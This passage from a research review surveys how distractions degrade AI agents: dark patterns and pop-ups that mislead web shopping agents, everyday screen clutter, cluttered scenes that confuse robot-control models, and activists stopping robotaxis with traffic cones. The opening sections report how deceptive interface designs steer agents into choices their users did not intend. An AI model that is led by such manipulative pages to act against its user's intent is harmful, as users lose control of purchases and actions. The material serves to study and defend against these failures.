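People also fall for misleading pages, but less often than agents do. *Dark patterns* are page designs that steer users into choices they did not intend. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), they steered people in 31% to 33% of attempts and agents in more than 70%. The designs worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more.

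*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) found that pop-ups still misled a later model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On simulated shopping sites, they misled it in 62% of cases with one prompt and 41% with another. With the first prompt, every personalised pop-up misled it.

### Everyday interruptions

In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary clutter instead of pop-ups designed to attract clicks. They added nine everyday disturbances to 369 desktop tasks. The table shows how many tasks two computer-use agents completed under some of these conditions.

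| Disturbance | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | 20.4% |
| Subtitles | 22.8% | 19.3% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 15.5% |
| Login check | 10.5% | 9.4% |

The marks and subtitles mainly gave the agents something extra to look at. Success was 1 to 3 percentage points lower with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 369 tasks. An agent without the password cannot get past a login check, so failures there are weak evidence of distraction.

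Pop-ups can distract an agent, and they can also obstruct it by covering a button or taking extra steps to close. Sun and colleagues saw UI-TARS-1.5-7B click pop-ups even when the button it needed was fully visible, so obstruction does not explain all the failures. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 4% to 8% of the tasks even without disturbances, so their results provide little evidence about distraction.

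Sun and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on tasks with disturbances and added a second model to detect unexpected changes. Success with pop-ups rose from 10.3% to 21.5%, while success without disturbances rose only from 24.2% to 27.8%. The training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with it.

*ENVS* (2026) describes a test that interrupts agents with distractions such as notifications and a simulated second user working in other programs. The interruptions never touch the files that determine whether the agent has succeeded, and an agent can always recover from them in a few actions.

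### Tests of newer models

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents attempted 207 tasks on websites and phone apps, with and without disturbances. The 42 kinds of disturbance ranged from incoming calls to fake search bars. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three tries.

All seven agents passed fewer tasks with disturbances. The table shows four of them, all running on GPT-5.5.

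| Agent | Without disturbances | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer (web) | 85.6% | 71.4% |
| WebVoyager (web) | 31.3% | 17.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | 40.0% | 25.7% |
| AppAgent (phone) | 40.0% | 8.6% |

The large differences between agents running on the same model suggest that the software around the model matters too. The phone results are less precise than the web results because they come from only 35 tasks.

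Allowing three tries probably makes disturbances look less harmful than they are for someone who runs an agent once. If every task were equally hard, Self-Operating Computer's scores would correspond to success on 48% of single tries without disturbances and 34% with them. The relative loss would be 28%, compared with 17% when the agent gets three tries.

The agents also acted less safely. The Claude agent avoided unsafe actions and consequences in 98.6% of runs without disturbances and 78.6% of runs with them. AppAgent's rate fell from 100% to 54.3%.

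Changes in how the screen looked lowered the pass rate least, by 16% of its original value. Misleading or contradictory content lowered it by 27%, and interruptions and delays by 35%. For individual kinds of disturbance, the loss ranged from almost nothing for blurred, grey screens to 100% for incoming calls, but these extremes are weak evidence because each kind had only about five tasks.

Disturbances can change the agent's route without stopping it from finishing the task. Wu and colleagues counted how many steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the route with disturbances into the one without, then divided by the length of the undisturbed route. Even when both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81, or about eight edits for every ten steps. Two undisturbed runs of the same task would also differ, so the disturbances may not have caused all of the difference.

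### When the interruption is over

A pop-up may also affect an agent after it has been closed. This resembles spread, because the pop-up changes how the agent handles a task that has nothing wrong with it. Liu and colleagues tested eight openly available phone agents on 116 tasks, and disturbances lowered their success rates by 13 to 36 percentage points. On tasks they had completed without a pop-up, some agents closed the pop-up correctly but then resumed the wrong part of the task, started over or stopped too early. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent that completes a task once will not always complete it again.

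The researchers then had one agent, GUI-Owl-7B, check before every action whether it was stuck in a loop, whether its last action had worked, whether something was in the way and whether it was still working on the original task. The number of failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The checks therefore seem to correct mistakes in general, not just those that disturbances cause.

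### Robots among other objects

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs movements for a robot. A fork near the spoon can hide the spoon or block the robot's arm. Even when it does neither, the fork can lead the model to reach for the wrong thing, and only this misjudgment resembles spread.

In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) added one to twelve household objects to simulated scenes, making 6,000 cluttered scenes. They left some space around the target, hid no more than half of it, and excluded objects that would have made the instruction ambiguous. The table shows the success rates of the three models they tested on every task.

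| Model | Without added objects | With added objects | With added objects, touching none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% |
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% |

Even when the robots succeeded, they usually touched an added object, so clutter was a physical obstacle. Hiding part of the target also lowered success rates. But some robots picked up the wrong object, such as a screwdriver instead of a spoon. In some failures, π0's gripper never came within half a metre of the target, which suggests it was heading for something else. *TAG* (2026) likewise attributes many failures to near misses and wrong objects, not to movements the robot could not make.

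At least one of the three models succeeded in about 67% of the cluttered scenes. If their successes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 79%, so the models tended to fail in the same scenes. Irrelevant text, by contrast, changed the answers to largely different questions in different language models. Physical obstacles may explain part of this difference, since an object in the way can stop a robot arm whichever model controls it. Some of the robot tasks were also harder than others for every model.

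Rasouli and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot arm running π0. They trained it on 42 demonstrations of each skill without clutter, and it succeeded in 47% of trials. After they added 45 demonstrations with clutter, it succeeded in 65%. But this roughly doubled the training data, so adding more demonstrations without clutter instead might have produced some of the same improvement.

### Ignoring clutter for the wrong reason

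In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten robot-control models in simulation. Five of them, including π0, did only slightly worse when the researchers added confusing objects. Other changes did far more harm. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% on the original tasks to 15.8% when the researchers moved the camera and 6.6% when they changed the arm's starting position.

The models also did much worse when the target had moved, which suggests they had partly memorised where to reach. In another test, the researchers changed the instruction from picking up alphabet soup to tomato sauce, with both items in the scene. After changes like this, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to reach for the original object. A robot that has memorised a location is hard to distract, but it may not be using the instruction to find the object.

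This may explain why π0 coped with clutter here but not in the experiment by Rasouli and colleagues. A robot that has to find its target in varied scenes has more chances to confuse it with something else.

### Removing clutter from the image but not the table

Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects of clutter more directly in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*. In simulation, they painted the irrelevant objects out of the camera image before π0 received it, while leaving the objects themselves on the table. The objects could still block the arm, but π0 could no longer mistake them for the target.

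With 18 objects similar to the target on the table, the robot-control model π0 put a spoon on a towel in 43.0% of trials. When the researchers edited those objects out of the model's camera images, it succeeded in 77.5%. In tests with no added objects and slightly different instructions, it had succeeded about 85% of the time. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from the objects' appearance in the images rather than from their physically blocking the robot.

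When the researchers filled the gaps with a single flat colour instead of a realistic background, the success rate was only 56.5%. The flat patches covered the same objects, so the patches themselves may have interfered with the model.

More specific instructions made some distractors more harmful. In another test, Song and colleagues added objects of the same kind as the target but with different features, such as colour. With four of these distractors, π0's success fell from 86% to 75% when the instruction specified a green spoon, and from 85% to 57% when it specified a spoon with a green handle. This fits the finding that irrelevant text does more harm when it contains another possible answer.

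On one task, putting a carrot on a plate, moderate clutter slightly improved the success rate, and painting the extra objects out of the image lowered it. Song and colleagues suggest that the clutter made the scene more like those in the training data. Painting objects out can also leave flaws in the image. *LENS* (2026) applies the same approach to π0.5, a successor to π0, but uses another program to choose which objects are irrelevant.

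Newer robot models do much better on altered scenes. On the benchmark by Fei and colleagues, the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the altered ones. When the arm started from a different position, the model succeeded in 96.2% of tasks, compared with 50.3% for the best of the ten models from 2025. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model succeeded in 96.75% of the original tasks and 80.03% of the altered ones. The overall scores for altered tasks combine clutter with changes in lighting, wording and camera position, so they do not show how much clutter alone still reduces success.

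### Traffic cones on driverless cars

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, reported for Fortune that the group Safe Street Rebel was protesting against the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services. Mission Local followed four activists for a night as they bicycled around stopping cars with cones. According to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), the group held dozens of these protests, and a car stayed still until someone removed the cone. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported that Waymo called the protests "vandalism".

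An anomaly such as a cone on the hood can stop a driverless car without corrupting its perception. The software may detect the cone, the street and the people nearby correctly, then stop because a safety rule forbids driving with an object on the hood. The cone may also block a sensor, in which case the car is missing information and has good reason to stop. The anomaly's effect has spread only if the cone makes the software misjudge something else that its sensors can still detect, such as a pedestrian or another car.

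News reports gave different explanations for why traffic cones stopped driverless cars in San Francisco. Futurism, citing Motherboard, said the cones seemed to block the roof lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones* said any fairly large object on the hood would stop the car. If so, the cone's usual meaning as a road marker was probably not the cause. But a large object could block a sensor or trigger a safety rule, and these reports don't establish which happened.

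The stopped car would look the same from the street in each case. To tell the cases apart, investigators would need the car's records of what it detected before and after someone added the cone, and of why it stopped. They could also put a cone and a plain box of the same size on the hood in turn, where neither would block the sensors' view of the road, and check whether the car still detected the same pedestrians and vehicles. Incident reports rarely contain this kind of evidence.
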